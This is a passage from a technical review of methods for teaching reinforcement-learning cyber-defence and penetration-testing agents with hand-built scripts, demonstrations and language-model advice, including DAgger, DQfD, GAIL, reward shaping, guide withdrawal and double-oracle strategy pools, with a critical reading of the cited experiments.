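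DAgger works well with a script as the teacher. Labelling thousands of situations is tedious for a human, but at the speed Wolk and colleagues measured, the Restore-only rule could label a million in six seconds. A script can also produce an action in any state, although the action may be poor in situations its writers never considered.

A script with a memory, such as the six-rule defender, can label the learner's episodes correctly only if it runs from the first turn of each episode and updates its memory with the actions the learner took. If it records its own recommended actions instead, its labels will soon be based on a game state that differs from the learner's.

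### When reinforcement learning takes over

DAgger removes much of the compounding error, but it still only trains the learner to imitate the hand-built agent. To do better than that agent, the learner has to switch to the environment's reward, and its score can fall sharply when it does. One common cause is the critic, PPO's second network, which predicts the return. Cloning trains only the policy, so the critic still has random weights at the switch. Möbius, Fischer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Curriculum Interleaved Online Behavior Cloning for Complex Reinforcement Learning Applications* that this often makes the learner forget a good initial policy.

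Suppose a cloned defender can expect a return of −2 when the network is quiet and −40 when the attacker holds the operational server, even though it responds correctly in both cases. An untrained critic might predict −20 for both. PPO subtracts the prediction from the return, so every action on the quiet network appears to have an advantage of +18, and every action in the emergency appears to have one of −20. PPO therefore makes Restore less likely when it is most needed. Clipping only slows this down, because at about 20% per update, an action's probability can still fall from 0.9 to roughly 0.1 in ten updates. Many implementations also subtract each batch's average advantage, but that removes only an error common to all states, and here the errors have opposite signs.

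A simple precaution is to freeze the clone's policy, let it play for a while, and train the critic on the returns from those episodes. A critic trained on the teacher's episodes would predict returns that are too high wherever the clone plays worse than the teacher.

Performance can still drop with a trained critic. PPO samples its actions from the policy, so it reaches states that the teacher avoided, where the clone's actions are close to guesses. Some of the drop may be useful if the learner is unlearning a rule that the reward doesn't support. The methods below try to ease the switch from imitation to reinforcement learning by training on rewards and the teacher's actions together.

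### DQfD: putting demonstrations into Q-learning

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, adapted the deep Q-network, whose value estimate for action a in state s is Q(s, a), to learn from recorded episodes. Their method, DQfD, needs a log that contains the state, the teacher's action, the reward and the next state for each turn. It first trains on this log alone, minimising a sum of four losses:

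J = J₁ + λ₁Jₙ + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

J₁ is the usual Q-learning loss, [r + γQ′(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]², where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a* is the action that the current network rates highest in s′, and Q′ is an older copy of the network, updated every 10,000 steps. Jₙ has the same form but adds up ten turns of real rewards before using an estimate, so the consequences of an action reach earlier turns faster. J_L2 penalises large weights to limit overfitting. Hester and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 and λ₃ to 0.00001.

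J_E makes the network imitate the teacher:

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_T)

The teacher's action is a_T, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the network assigns a value of −3 to the teacher's action, Restore, and −1 to a decoy, the loss is (−1 + 0.8) − (−3) = 2.8. The loss reaches zero once Restore's value is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

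Without this term, nothing in the log would correct the values of actions that the teacher never took. Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest value in the next state, so these arbitrary values would spread to other states. This would be especially likely in CAGE 2, where rewards are never positive, because a new network with outputs near zero gives every untried action an almost perfect value. But the margin has to suit the scale of the rewards. Hester and colleagues compressed their rewards with a logarithm, which would turn a penalty of 10 into one of about 2.4.

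After 750,000 updates on the log, the agent starts to play, taking a random action 1% of the time. It adds its own turns to the stored data and overwrites the oldest of them when space runs out. It never deletes the demonstrations, and it gives them extra priority when sampling. J_E applies only to the demonstrations. If the script that produced them is flawed, the margin keeps favouring the script's mistakes in the recorded states for as long as training lasts.

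Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using a human player's episodes as demonstrations. Over the first million steps, it scored higher than a similar learner without demonstrations on 41 of the games, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the player's best episode in 14 games. Pure imitation fell short of the player in all 42. The researchers removed individual losses in two games, and without J_E the agent started much worse and improved more slowly. A learner that only started with demonstrations in its memory also did worse than the full method.

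These results come from video games, with a human teacher. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is probably the closest military example. It applied DQfD to five cooperating drones, again with human demonstrations. Hester and colleagues often could not predict their player's actions, even on the recorded data, and suspected that humans use information the network lacks. A script that uses only the learner's observations might therefore be easier to copy.

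### Rules as live guides in a combat simulation

Möbius and colleagues, from Airbus Defence and Space and the German armed forces, ran the most direct test covered here of using hand-written rules to teach a learner. Their learner plays a battalion commander in ReLeGSim, a simulated ground battle in which one side tries to capture an area and the other tries to hold it. The scenarios come in 12 levels, and the learner has to win 70% of its games at its current highest level before it moves up. Training can take up to three weeks.

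Their method, interleaved online behaviour cloning, runs a rule-based agent in the background. On every turn of a guided level, the rules name the action they would take in the learner's current situation. As in DAgger, the advice therefore covers states that the learner reached by itself, but reinforcement learning goes on at the same time. The training objective is

J = J_RL + β × (average log-probability of the rules' action)

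where J_RL is the objective of a version of PPO that collects experience in parallel, and β sets the strength of the imitation. (The formula in the paper draws the action from the learner's own policy, but the description calls for the rules' action.) β starts at 2 in the main runs and falls steadily to zero over 40 million steps. The policy and the critic learn together from the beginning, so there is no switch to an untrained critic. Computing the rules' advice added a negligible amount of training time.

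The rules guided only the first three levels. In levels 1 and 2 they moved units to a set position, and in level 3 they made a flanking attack that won 45% of its games. Even so, the guided learner needed less than half as many steps as an unguided one, and it reached the highest level in about a third of the steps. It also won more often in the levels where it had no guide, though the published win rates stop at level 8.

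More guidance sometimes led to worse results. A run that reduced β to zero over 300 million steps did worse than one that did so over 100 million. Starting β at 4 gave faster early progress than starting it at 1, but the lower value led to a higher win rate later. Möbius and colleagues conclude that a script's guidance hinders learning once the scenarios become too hard for the script. They don't report how many times they repeated each run, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

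### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, replaces the comparison of individual actions with a contest between two networks. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced it in 2016, and Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *GAIL-PT*, brought it to penetration testing. One network is the learner's policy. The other, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and outputs a number D(s, a) between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely it is that the pair came from the learner and not from the teacher. Training seeks

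min over π, max over D of: E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_teacher[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where E is an average over the pairs from each source. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets how strongly the method encourages that randomness.

To implement it, engineers collect the teacher's state-action pairs and let the learner play a batch of episodes. They train the discriminator, D, to output 1 for the learner's pairs and 0 for the teacher's. They then give each of the learner's turns a reward of −log D(s, a) and update the policy and critic with PPO or a similar algorithm. A pair that the discriminator confidently attributes to the learner (D = 0.9) gets a reward of 0.105, while one it attributes to the teacher (D = 0.1) gets 2.3. They repeat the cycle until the discriminator can do no better than chance (0.5). *GAIL-PT* uses opposite conventions for D in its text and its algorithm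 listings, so anyone working from the paper needs to choose one first.

A GAIL learner practises in the environment, unlike a clone, and earns less reward when it strays into states that the teacher doesn't visit. It can therefore learn to return to the teacher's states, which reduces compounding error, but this takes far more simulator time than cloning. The reward is also always positive, so the learner can collect more of it by making an episode last longer. That does no harm in a CAGE episode of fixed length, but it gives a penetration-testing agent a reason to delay when it should finish quickly. If the teacher is a script that can label any state, DAgger corrects the learner more directly, so GAIL makes most sense when only the teacher's logs survive.

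### Demonstrations in penetration testing

Zennaro and Erdődi (2020) ran an early test in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the attacker must find a weakness and retrieve a hidden token, the flag. Their simulated server had four ports, and the agent normally lost one point for each action and gained 100 for the flag. They gave three learners 100, 200 or 500 demonstrations, followed by 100 episodes of ordinary training. Human experts defined the demonstration sequences to represent a "hypothetical" attacker, so they are closer to hand-written examples than to recordings of real play, although Zennaro and Erdődi don't say in the main text whether a script generated them.

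A learner without demonstrations needed almost 2,000 episodes to match one given 100 demonstrations, and all of its 100,000 episodes to match one given 500. Zennaro and Erdődi put the saving at one order of magnitude. If each demonstration counts as an episode, that fits the first comparison (2,000 against 200) but not the second (100,000 against 600), where the saving is about 167-fold. The paper also says that the experiment used the same setting as an earlier one, which ran for a million episodes. Demonstrations seem to help, but it is unclear how much, and Zennaro and Erdődi acknowledge that all the learners remained far from optimal.

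*GAIL-PT* took its demonstrations from successful runs of agents already trained with reinforcement learning, not from hand-written rules, which Chen and colleagues considered too difficult and expensive to collect from experts. They first tested the method on Metasploitable2, a deliberately vulnerable machine, and compared it with DeepExploit, an existing learned attacker. Adding GAIL to DeepExploit's algorithm produced 75.7% more successful takeovers over 200,000 training episodes, and adding it to a parallel form of PPO produced 46.5% more than DeepExploit. Part of the second gain came from the change of algorithm, since parallel PPO also beat DeepExploit without demonstrations. Adding more demonstrations helped up to about 55,000 state-action pairs.

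They then combined GAIL with Q-learning on simulated networks. With 5,000 demonstration pairs, the number of training rounds needed to find the best attack path fell from 4,000 to 3,000 on a network of eight machines, and from 3,000 to 2,000 on one of 23. These gains are modest given that the demonstrations already contained the solution. Each network had a single best path, which took nine steps on the smaller one. Another agent had to find that path first, and Chen and colleagues then repeated it to enlarge the sample.

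Many older penetration-testing studies also made the task easier by letting the agent see the full state of the network. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) criticises this assumption because gathering information is a central part of the job. The assumption also makes copying easier, since the learner never has to guess what information the teacher based its choice on.

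Recent work has trained language models to copy human experts. *Pentest-R1* (2025) starts from more than 500 expert walkthroughs of practice machines. Its pipeline extracts each command and its result, a second language model writes plausible reasoning for the command, and people proofread the finished examples. The first of two training stages rewards the model for reproducing the expert's commands, with a full point for an exact match. Although this stage is a form of reinforcement learning, the model is still copying a fixed log, so it cannot practise recovering from its own mistakes.

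In *Adaptive Cyber Defense Through Hybrid Learning* (2025), network defenders train by reinforcement learning in CybORG and then copy their own highest-scoring episodes instead of an outside teacher's. The paper reports rewards up to 23% higher than with reinforcement learning alone for a defender trained against a single type of attacker, and about 18% higher for one trained against several. Engineers could filter a hand-built agent's log in the same way and clone only its best episodes, but some of those will have gone well only because the attacker happened to make little progress.

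## Guiding the learner during reinforcement learning and withdrawing the guide

Cloning a hand-built agent before reinforcement learning leaves the learner without help once reinforcement learning begins, which is when its score often falls. Engineers can instead keep the hand-built agent running as a teacher early in reinforcement learning and withdraw it later. On every turn, the teacher outputs the action it would take. This advice can be used in the learner's reward, its choice of action, the loss that updates its network, or its observation.

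Tholl and colleagues compared all four teacher-guided methods on CAGE 2, with ten runs of 500 episodes for each version and an unguided PPO learner as the baseline. Their teacher was a PPO agent rather than a hand-built one. It had trained for only 100 episodes, so it was good enough to help the learners at first but weak enough for them to overtake.

Their scores can't be compared directly with official CAGE 2 scores because they use a different scale. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (Tholl, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the details. Episodes last 32 turns. Tholl removed Monitor and the decoys and added Isolate, which disconnects a machine, Unisolate, which reconnects it, and Patch, which makes an attack on it less likely to succeed. With six kinds of action and 13 machines, the defender has 78 choices. Tholl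 also rescaled each turn's reward to lie between −2.5 and +2.5, so a perfect episode scores 80. The unguided learner ended at about 60, which corresponds to a loss of about 52 points in the original units.

### Advice through the reward or the choice of action

The simplest channel is a bonus for agreeing with the teacher. If r is the environment's reward, the learner trains on

r′ = r + c₁ if it takes the teacher's action
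r′ = r + c₂ if it takes a different action on the machine the teacher chose
r′ = r otherwise

Tholl and colleagues set c₁ to 2.5 and c₂ to 1. In one version they stopped the bonuses after 40 episodes, and in another they cut them by 10% after every eight episodes, the interval between PPO's updates. Neither version did visibly better than plain PPO.

The 2.5-point bonus was certainly large enough, since it equals the best reward the environment can give for a turn, but the learner may have received it too rarely. Early in training, when advice should help most, a learner that picks at random from 78 actions matches the teacher only about three times in the 256 turns between updates, and picks another action on the right machine about 16 times.

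*Action masking* avoids this problem by changing the probabilities from which the learner draws its action. If π(a) is the learner's own probability for action a, the masked probability is

π_masked(a) = M(a) π(a) / Σ over b of [M(b) π(b)]

where M is 1 for the teacher's action and c for every other. At c = 0 the teacher makes every decision, and at c = 1 the mask has no effect.

With a mask, the learner started with a score of about 50, roughly the teacher's level. In the best version, Tholl and colleagues kept c at 0 for eight episodes and then raised it by 0.25 every eight episodes. The score fell to about 40 while they did so. According to the thesis, this learner scored higher than the baseline for about 50 episodes and never fell below it, but it didn't settle on a good final policy any sooner.

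The dip probably occurred because the learner had learned little from the teacher while the teacher was choosing the actions. The mask affected only how actions were sampled, and PPO kept updating the unmasked probabilities. With c at 0, every recorded action was the teacher's, so PPO had no alternatives to compare it with. The critic would also have learned to predict the teacher's usual return, leaving the average advantage near zero. PPO's updates would then have done little to make the teacher's actions more likely.

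The withdrawal was also less gradual than it looks. Suppose the learner still gives each of the 78 actions the same probability. When c rises from 0 to 0.25, the chance of taking the teacher's action drops from 100% to

(1/78) / (1/78 + 0.25 × 77/78) ≈ 5%

For the teacher to keep control of half the turns, c would have to be 1/77, or about 0.013. The drop would be smaller for a learner that already acts more like the teacher. Setting the teacher's share of turns directly, as DAgger does, would be easier.

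Tholl tried several other masks in the thesis. The score dropped more after withdrawal when PPO's updates also used the masked probabilities. When the mask stayed at full strength until episode 48, the learner took longer to catch up with the baseline. Another version restricted the learner to the teacher's chosen machine but let it choose what to do there. With this mask, the score started lower and dropped less, but its lowest point, about 30, was still below the lowest point with the single-action mask.

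### Advice through the loss or the observation

An *auxiliary loss* adds imitation to the objective that PPO minimises:

L = σ L_PPO + (1 − σ) [−log π(a_T | o)] − c₄ H(π)

L_PPO is PPO's usual policy loss, a_T is the teacher's action, o is the observation and H(π) measures how random the policy is. Tholl and colleagues print a plus sign before the last term, but the effect they describe, more exploration as c₄ rises, requires a minus sign. When σ is 0, the learner only imitates the teacher, in states the learner itself has reached, and when σ is 1, it trains with ordinary PPO. The formula resembles the one Möbius and colleagues used with hand-written rules in their combat simulation.

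Tholl and colleagues started σ at 0 and either raised it by 0.25 every eight episodes or switched it to 1 after 24 episodes. They slowly increased c₄ during the guided phase so that the learner would explore more as it became independent, then reduced it again. Under both schedules, the learner reached the teacher's level by about episode 20. Plain PPO reached that level at about episode 110 and matched the guided learners by about episode 180. With the auxiliary loss, the learner performed badly at first because the teacher never acts and the untrained learner makes its own mistakes, but this method worked faster than any other single channel.

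Counting the teacher's own training, the guided approach took more episodes than plain PPO. The teacher needed 100 episodes and the learner another 20, for a total of 120, while plain PPO reached the same level in 110. A hand-built teacher needs no training episodes, so using one would take about 90 fewer episodes than plain PPO. But the PPO teacher was easy to copy because it read the same inputs as its learner, and a script that remembers old alerts could be harder to copy.

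For the remaining channel, engineers append the teacher's advice to the observation and let the learner decide what to make of it:

o′ = [o, encoding of a_T]

Tholl and colleagues encoded the recommended action as a single number between 0 and 1, as seven binary digits, and as a list of 78 entries with a 1 at the recommended action. None of these produced a visible gain. To find out why, they used LIME, a method that makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to estimate how much each part of the input matters. After 500 episodes with the list encoding, the entry for the recommended action ranked second in influence among all the inputs, yet that action wasn't among the learner's four most likely choices. With the single number, the recommended action was the learner's most likely choice, but the advice had made it slightly less likely.

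The learner's starting weights don't connect entry 37 of the list with action 37, so it has to discover 78 such connections from the reward. That may be at least as hard as learning to defend the network directly. The method also makes the teacher difficult to withdraw, because the finished policy still needs the extra input.

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) again used a PPO teacher and combined the channels in a later paper with the same title as the thesis, *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*. Combining a bonus with the extra input made no difference. Masking with the extra input started well but fell below plain PPO after the guidance ended. Masking with the auxiliary loss worked best. The mask let the teacher act while the learner was still poor, and the loss taught the learner to choose the same actions, so its score didn't dip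 when the mask was removed. Plain PPO still caught up by about episode 170. The thesis reports that every version scored about the same by episode 500, so guidance from this modest teacher helped only early in training.

### Bonuses that change the goal and bonuses that don't

Even if the learner did find the agreement bonus, it could come to prefer a worse policy. Suppose the teacher scores 50 per episode and a better defender scores 60, but copying the teacher earns an extra 2.5 points per turn. If the better defender chose a different machine from the teacher on more than four turns, it would lose over 10 points in bonuses and have a lower total. While the bonus stays at full strength, the learner therefore has a reason to stop improving once it matches the teacher.

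A bonus that applies only in certain situations creates a different problem. Suppose a script recommends Restore after an intrusion and nothing otherwise, and the learner gets 2 points each time it follows the advice. Restore loses one point in the official CAGE 2 scoring, so the learner gains nearly one point overall from each intrusion it cleans up on the next turn. It gains nothing while the network is quiet, so it does best by letting the attacker back in.

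Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell solved this problem in 1999 in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. They gave each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and made the bonus for moving from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T turns, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + ... = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

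because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the learner can't influence the state in which it starts. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. The same argument applies from any later state: the value of every action there shifts by −Φ(s), which leaves their order unchanged.

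Suppose the potential is −40 when the attacker holds the operational server and −5 when the network is clean. Ignoring the discount, a defender that recovers the server receives a bonus of 35. If it lets the attacker return, it loses 35, so repeating the cycle earns no net bonus. An agreement bonus is not subtracted later in this way. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other bonus calculated from the state, the action and the next state is safe in every environment. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular environment, but the engineers would have to check.

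In a game of fixed length, if the engineers don't set the final state's potential to zero, a fraction γ^T of it stays in the return and favours policies that end the game in a state with high potential. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100 turns, that fraction is about 37%.

Engineers could derive the potential Φ from a hand-built agent by running it many times from a range of states and averaging its returns from each. The expected value of r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then the amount by which an action improves on the agent's average return from that state. It averages zero if the learner does what the agent would have done, and it is positive if the learner finds something better. The learner therefore gets faster feedback without being rewarded merely for copying the agent. This requires a great many simulated games, and the potential is badly wrong wherever the engineers run too few of them.

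Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee covers which policy is best, but not whether the learner will find it sooner. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of shaping at three strengths on the first two CAGE challenges. Their potential was lower when the compromised machines were more important and the compromise more serious. After 300,000 turns, the best of the three strengths scored worse than plain PPO in three of four settings.

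There is also evidence that hand-written rewards can make a defender worse even without a teacher. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders in Yawning Titan, a simple network simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 machines. One reward subtracted a point for each compromised machine and also subtracted points for defensive actions. Another gave +1 only when no machine was compromised and −1 only when all of them were. Averaged over all network sizes, defenders trained on the second reward lost fewer machines to the attacker and trained more steadily. The rarer signal still had to be one the learner would encounter, and a reward with only the −1 for losing the whole network gave the worst results of the five tested. Bates and colleagues didn't test agreement bonuses, but their results are a reason to be careful about adding any term that the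 goal doesn't require.

### When to withdraw the guide

Engineers can withdraw the guidance abruptly, by keeping it constant and then switching it off, or gradually, by reducing its weight in steps. Gradual withdrawal caused a smaller dip with masking, but the choice of schedule hardly mattered for the auxiliary loss. When Möbius and colleagues faded out their combat rules, they found that slower isn't always better. All of these schedules are based on time, so engineers have to guess in advance when the learner will be ready.

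In jump-start reinforcement learning, which Ikechukwu Uchendu and colleagues introduced in 2022, the guide plays the first h turns of each episode and the learner plays the rest. h decreases as the learner's performance improves.

```
Set h to nearly the full length of an episode.
Repeat until h = 0:
    Play episodes: the guide acts on turns 1 to h,
        the learner acts on the remaining turns.
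    Train the learner.
    If the pair scores about as well as before, reduce h.
```

In a 100-turn CAGE game, a script might defend the network for 90 turns and leave the last ten to the learner. The learner would start with the network in a state that a competent defender had left it in, and its mistakes could do damage for only ten turns. Once it handled those turns well, it would take over at turn 80, then at turn 70, and so on until it played the whole game. The guide only has to choose actions, so it can be a script, a trained neural network or a person. Uchendu and colleagues mainly used guides learned from recorded data, on simulated robot tasks.

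They also proved a theorem about the time this takes. Some problems are so hard to explore that a learner starting from nothing, and trying random actions now and then, needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With a suitable guide, the growth is only polynomial. A guide is suitable if

d*_t(s) / d^g_t(s) ≤ C for every turn t and every state s

where d*_t(s) is the probability that the best policy is in state s on turn t, d^g_t(s) is the same probability for the guide, and C is some finite number. (States count as the same if they agree in every feature that affects the choice of action.) If the best policy reaches a state in 10% of games and the guide reaches it in 1%, the ratio is 10. If the guide never reaches it, the ratio is infinite and the theorem promises nothing.

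The assumption is about which states the guide reaches. The guide can act badly in them, because the learner can find better actions once it has control there. But the guide may need to play well to reach them. A good CAGE 2 defender would probably have several decoys in place by turn 50. The Restore-only heuristic never sets one, so it never reaches those states, and no finite C exists. Learning might still succeed in practice, since the learner can try decoys itself, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. The learner may also keep the guide's blind spots after the guide is withdrawn, whether by this schedule or any other.

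### Language models as replacement teachers

A PPO teacher has to be trained first, and a good script takes expertise to write. A language model seems to avoid both requirements because its training already included a lot of text about security. Tholl and colleagues tested four small language models on 100 invented CAGE situations, comparing the models' answers with ones they had chosen by hand. The best, Cyber-Risk-Llama8B, scored 45.5 out of 100.

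Much of this teacher's knowledge still came from people, as it does with a script. The model favoured machines with "enterprise" in their names even when the prompt ranked the operational server higher, so the researchers replaced all the names with labels such as "host8". They listed the most important machines first because the model gave more weight to whatever came early in the prompt. They also defined each action and stated how many steps separated each machine from the operational server.

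They used the model with a mask and an auxiliary loss, at full strength for 32 episodes and then reduced to zero by episode 64. The learner started well but became far too certain of one action. In one example, a learner trained only on the model's advice gave its first choice a probability of 99.96%. For agents trained by reinforcement learning alone, that probability was 22% after 100 episodes and 55% after 10,000. At 99.96%, a defender tries a different action about once every 78 of these short episodes, so it hardly explores, like an overconfident clone.

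To address this, they used the language model's probabilities for all the options instead of a single recommendation. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so they multiplied its probabilities for each action and each machine to get a probability for each of the 78 combinations. The auxiliary loss then measured how far the learner's whole distribution was from the model's. After the guidance ended, this learner averaged about 68, compared with about 59 for the one that had copied single actions. It began at about 55, compared with about 25 for plain PPO. Plain PPO caught up at about episode 4,800, so the researchers estimated that the guidance saved roughly 4,500 episodes. The final policies were about equally good.

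Needing fewer episodes does not necessarily save time, because the model took 3.69 seconds to answer each new question on a powerful server. If all 2,048 turns of the guided phase raised new questions, answering them would take about two hours, though a cache of earlier answers would reduce this. The 4,500 saved episodes contain 144,000 turns, so without the cache the method would save time only if simulating a turn and training on it took more than about 50 milliseconds. A script that answers in microseconds would add almost no time.

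One experiment in the thesis comes closer to using a hand-built teacher. Tholl expanded the prompt with step-by-step instructions for choosing an action, including constraints such as never using Remove or Restore on a machine without suspicious files or processes. The model was now largely carrying out written rules, and it defended the network much better than with any earlier prompt. It guided the learner at full strength for 240 episodes, and Tholl withdrew the guidance over the next 80.

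The learner's score dropped during the withdrawal. Plain PPO caught up with it by about episode 1,200, and neither of them reached the model's own level in 10,000 episodes. Tholl tried seven ways to prevent the drop:

- giving the learner a critic that had already trained for 10,000 episodes
- training the critic more during the handover
- adding the model's advice to the critic's loss
- changing the learning rates
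- freezing the critic after the handover
- reducing the guidance by 1% at a time
- waiting until episode 2,000 to begin

Lower learning rates and slower withdrawals only delayed the drop, and freezing the critic made it worse. Tholl concluded that the critic couldn't be the only cause and pointed to the learner's extreme certainty, because a small change in the network's output can then greatly change the other actions' probabilities. Extreme certainty explains the slow improvement after the drop better than the drop itself. The network gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so lowering the top action's score by one unit would only reduce its probability from 99.96% to 99.89%. The scores must have changed much more than that to cause the drop, and the experiments don't show why.

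Another learner imitated the same model for 240 episodes, through the auxiliary loss alone, and then stopped learning. It kept almost all of the model's performance with 64,910 parameters, compared with the model's eight billion. The network could therefore represent the teacher's policy, and reinforcement learning had made the learned policy worse. With a teacher this strong, the frozen copy was the better defender. Tholl also trained plain PPO for 50,000 episodes, and its average never stayed above the model's level.

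### Ask the Expert

Martinez and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to set reward bonuses instead of choosing actions. PPO plays 2,048 turns between updates, and the program marks each turn on which the attacker has spread to a new machine. Every ten updates, starting with the twentieth, it shows the model up to 20 recent cases that went badly and asks which action suits each machine. In CAGE 2 the model may answer Analyse, Remove or Restore, and in CAGE 1 it may also choose a decoy. On a marked turn, the learner's reward becomes

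r′ = r + 0.01 × w(a)

where w is 1 for the model's recommended action on that machine and, for other responses there, 0.5 for Restore, 0.3 for Remove and 0.15 for Analyse. Advice expires after a while, and the finished defender doesn't use the model at all.

The table gives the average scores over 100-turn games. "Shaping" is the best of the three potential-based versions. The early scores come from 75,000 turns of training in the first row and 100,000 in the others, and the final scores from 300,000.

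| Challenge and attacker | Ask the Expert, early | PPO, early | Ask the Expert, final | PPO, final | Shaping, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B_line | −59.6 | −80.5 | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.9 | −36.8 | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, B_line | −61.3 | −89.7 | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −98.8 | −139.9 | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

The method was ahead in all four settings. Its early lead over PPO ranged from about 9 to 41 points. By the end, the lead was under 4 points except against Meander in CAGE 1, where it was 18. Each evaluation used 20 games, and the paper doesn't state how many training runs were averaged, so the smaller final differences could be due to chance.

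It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the language model, because the reward contains several hand-written parts. Before any advice arrives, every machine has small default bonuses for Restore (w = 0.1) and Remove (w = 0.05). After each consultation, if the attacker had spread to a machine missing from the model's advice, the program gives that machine a full-weight bonus for Restore. This is close to the old Restore-only heuristic, applied when restoring makes the most sense. People also wrote different instructions for the model to suit each attacker. Martinez and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which would keep all these rules and remove the model.

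The timing adds to the doubt. At the published settings, with one copy of the simulator running, the learner first consults the guide after 40,960 turns and again after 61,440. By 50,000 turns, the guided learner was already well ahead of PPO against B_line in CAGE 1 (−86.7 versus −122.9), although it had received advice only once and had used it in only four updates.

The bonuses also look too small for such an effect. They can add at most one point to a 100-turn game, as much as a single Restore loses. Martinez and colleagues mention that they normalised the data during training, but they don't specify whether this included the rewards. If it did, the bonuses would be relatively larger. A run with the hand-written bonuses alone, over the same random seeds, would show whether the learner needed the model or would have done as well with a few lines of rules.

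## Starting a security game's strategy pool from hand-built strategies

In the studies described so far, the attacker never adapts, but a real intruder who found one route blocked would try another. Training a new attacker against each new defender may lead to a cycle in which the attacker keeps moving to whichever route the latest defender has left open. The *double oracle* method instead trains each new strategy against a mixture of strategies from the opponent's whole pool. That pool can start with a single hand-written strategy.

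### Double oracle with three gates

H. Brendan McMahan, Geoff Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced double oracle in 2003. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, describe it as a loop of three steps:

1. Solve the *restricted game*, in which each side may use only the strategies in its pool. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by switching alone. It is usually *mixed*, which means that each side picks from its pool at random with fixed probabilities.
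2. For each side, find the best response to the opponent's mixture among all possible strategies, including those outside the pool. The procedure that finds it is the "oracle".
3. Add the best responses to the pools and start again. Stop when neither side has anything new to add.

If the best responses are exact, the process ends with an equilibrium of the full game.

Suppose a defender can guard one of three gates. An attacker who picks an unguarded gate gains 1 point at gate 1, 2 at gate 2 or 3 at gate 3, and the defender loses the same amount. An attack on the guarded gate gains nothing. Each player's pool starts with one poor hand-written strategy, "guard gate 1" for the defender and "attack gate 1" for the attacker.

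| Round | Gates in the guard's pool | Gates in the attacker's pool | Solution of the restricted game | Defender's loss | New strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Guard 1; attack 1 | 0 | Attack 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 3 | Guard 1; attack 3 | 3 | Guard 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | Guard 1 (0.25) or 3 (0.75); attack 1 (0.75) or 3 (0.25) | 0.75 | Attack 2 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Guard 1 or 3; attack 2 | 2 | Guard 2 |
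| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Guard 2 (0.4) or 3 (0.6); attack 2 (0.6) or 3 (0.4) | 1.2 | None |

In round 3, let x be the probability that the defender guards gate 1. An attack on gate 1 gains 1 − x on average, and an attack on gate 3 gains 3x. The defender minimizes the larger of the two by setting them equal, which gives x = 0.25 and a loss of 0.75. But the defender never guards gate 2, so the attacker's best response is to attack it and gain 2.

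In round 5, let y be the probability of guarding gate 2. Attacks on gates 2 and 3 gain 2(1 − y) and 3y, which are equal at y = 0.4, so the defender loses 1.2. Gate 1 is unguarded, but an attacker would gain only 1 there. Both of the original strategies now have probability zero, so the bad start slowed the process but didn't change the result. If the pools had started with "guard gate 3" and "attack gate 3", the process would have reached the same answer in three rounds instead of five.

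That result depends on exact best responses. Suppose the attacker is a learner that never discovers gate 2 during training. In round 3 neither side finds a strategy to add, so the process stops. The defender appears to lose 0.75 per game, but an attacker who knew about gate 2 would take 2 points every time. The defender would do just as well by choosing a gate at random.

A hand-written "attack gate 2" in the starting pool would have prevented this, because the guard would have had to respond to it whether or not the attacker's training could find it. The most valuable attacks to write by hand may therefore be the ones that a learner is unlikely to discover, even if they aren't the strongest. (Researchers have also used recorded episodes from heuristic attackers to train a language-model attacker.)

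### Replacing gates with learned policies

Unlike the three gates, the possible policies for defending a computer network are too numerous to list. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), introduced by Marc Lanctot and colleagues in 2017, therefore uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. Each entry in a pool is now a complete policy, either a script or a trained network. No formula gives how well one policy does against another, so PSRO estimates this by playing them against each other in a simulator and averaging the results.

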